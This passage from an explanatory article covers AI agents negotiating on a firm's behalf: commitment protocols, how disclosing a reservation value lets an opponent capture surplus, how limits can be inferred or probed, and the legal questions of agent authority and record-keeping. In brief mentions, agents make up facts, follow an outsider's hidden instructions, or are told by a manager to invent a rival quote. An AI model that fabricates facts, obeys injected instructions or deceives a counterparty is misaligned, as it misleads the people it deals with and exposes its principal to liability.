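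A negotiation protocol can also check messages as they pass between the two agents. The one in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* rejects messages that break the format or arrive out of turn, and records the rest. These checks show that both sides followed the procedure, but not whether a stated limit is real.

The same work includes an auction format in which bidders commit to scrambled numbers, much as the employee with the ten-sided die offered to do. The firm could commit to its threshold this way, adding a random number so that the vendor couldn't find the threshold by trying every likely price. After the negotiation, the vendor could confirm that the firm had chosen 970 beforehand. The vendor would learn the number too late for this to improve the first offer, but a firm that repeatedly proves its claims could earn a reputation for honest limits.

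### What disclosure gives away

A visible limit can discourage a better offer, so the agent in the table reveals its limit only after the vendor has asked for more. The firm may still pay more than it had to, since a vendor who opened at 990 might eventually have come down to 960.

Liu measured how much an agent can lose by revealing its reservation value. A scripted agent won, on average, 70 percent of the most it could gain. When Liu added one sentence stating the lowest value its principal would accept, the agent won nothing. This is close to a worst case, because the simulated opponent always exploited the information and real opponents often don't. A refusal rule limits the damage, because an agent given only the number 970 can't reveal that its principal's reservation value is 1,000.

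But the firm can reveal the 1,000 by disclosing too much about how it chose the limit. Suppose the vendor knows that the firm insists on 30 percent of the surplus, that its maximum price is 970, and that it estimates the vendor's costs at 900. If the licence is worth *v* to the firm, then

*v* − 970 = 0.3 × (*v* − 900)

and *v* is 1,000. The firm can safely disclose the price or the percentage, but it should avoid disclosing both.

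Cryptography can hide the limit, but this also hides the commitment, and a vendor who doesn't know the limit can't raise its offer to meet it. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) describes a way to prove that an offer falls within an agent's private limits without revealing them. At the start, the system also gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the two sides' price ranges overlap. A vendor who could repeat this check with different prices could find the firm's limit among 100 possible prices in seven attempts, so the firm should allow only one check per negotiation.

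### A record of authority

A court or regulator will want to know who authorised the agent, what limits it had, and whether it exceeded them. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* raises these questions about Project Deal, where agents made binding choices after only a short interview with their owners. The article quotes Anthropic's conclusion that legal frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet".

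In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, allows software agents to form a contract even if no person reviews the terms. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law took a similar approach in its 2024 model law on automated contracting, although a model law has no force until a country enacts it. Liability is less settled, particularly when an agent makes up a fact or follows an outsider's hidden instructions.

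A secret limit may not protect the firm from its agent's mistake. Under ordinary agency law, a firm may have to honour a deal that exceeds its agent's private instructions if the firm's conduct gave the other side good reason to think the agent had authority. The firm would probably be in a stronger position to contest its agent's acceptance of 990 if the vendor had already seen a mandate with a limit of 970.

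Refusing a profitable offer is generally lawful, even where the law requires good faith. English courts don't enforce a general duty to negotiate in good faith, and the duty in the US Uniform Commercial Code covers the performance and enforcement of contracts, not the talks beforehand. French law requires good faith in negotiations but lets either side break them off. Lying about a rival quote can create liability in all three countries. In talks with a union, however, an American employer who arrives with a fixed offer and refuses to discuss it risks breaching a legal duty to bargain.

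The firm should keep the signed mandate, each version of the rule, the offers and messages, and any exceptions managers approved. AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute about what the buyer authorised. *Mandato* (2026) proposes linking the entries in such a record cryptographically, so that nobody can alter one unnoticed, and using electronic signatures that European law already recognises. The other side can also use a complete record against the firm, for example to prove that a manager told the agent to invent a rival quote.
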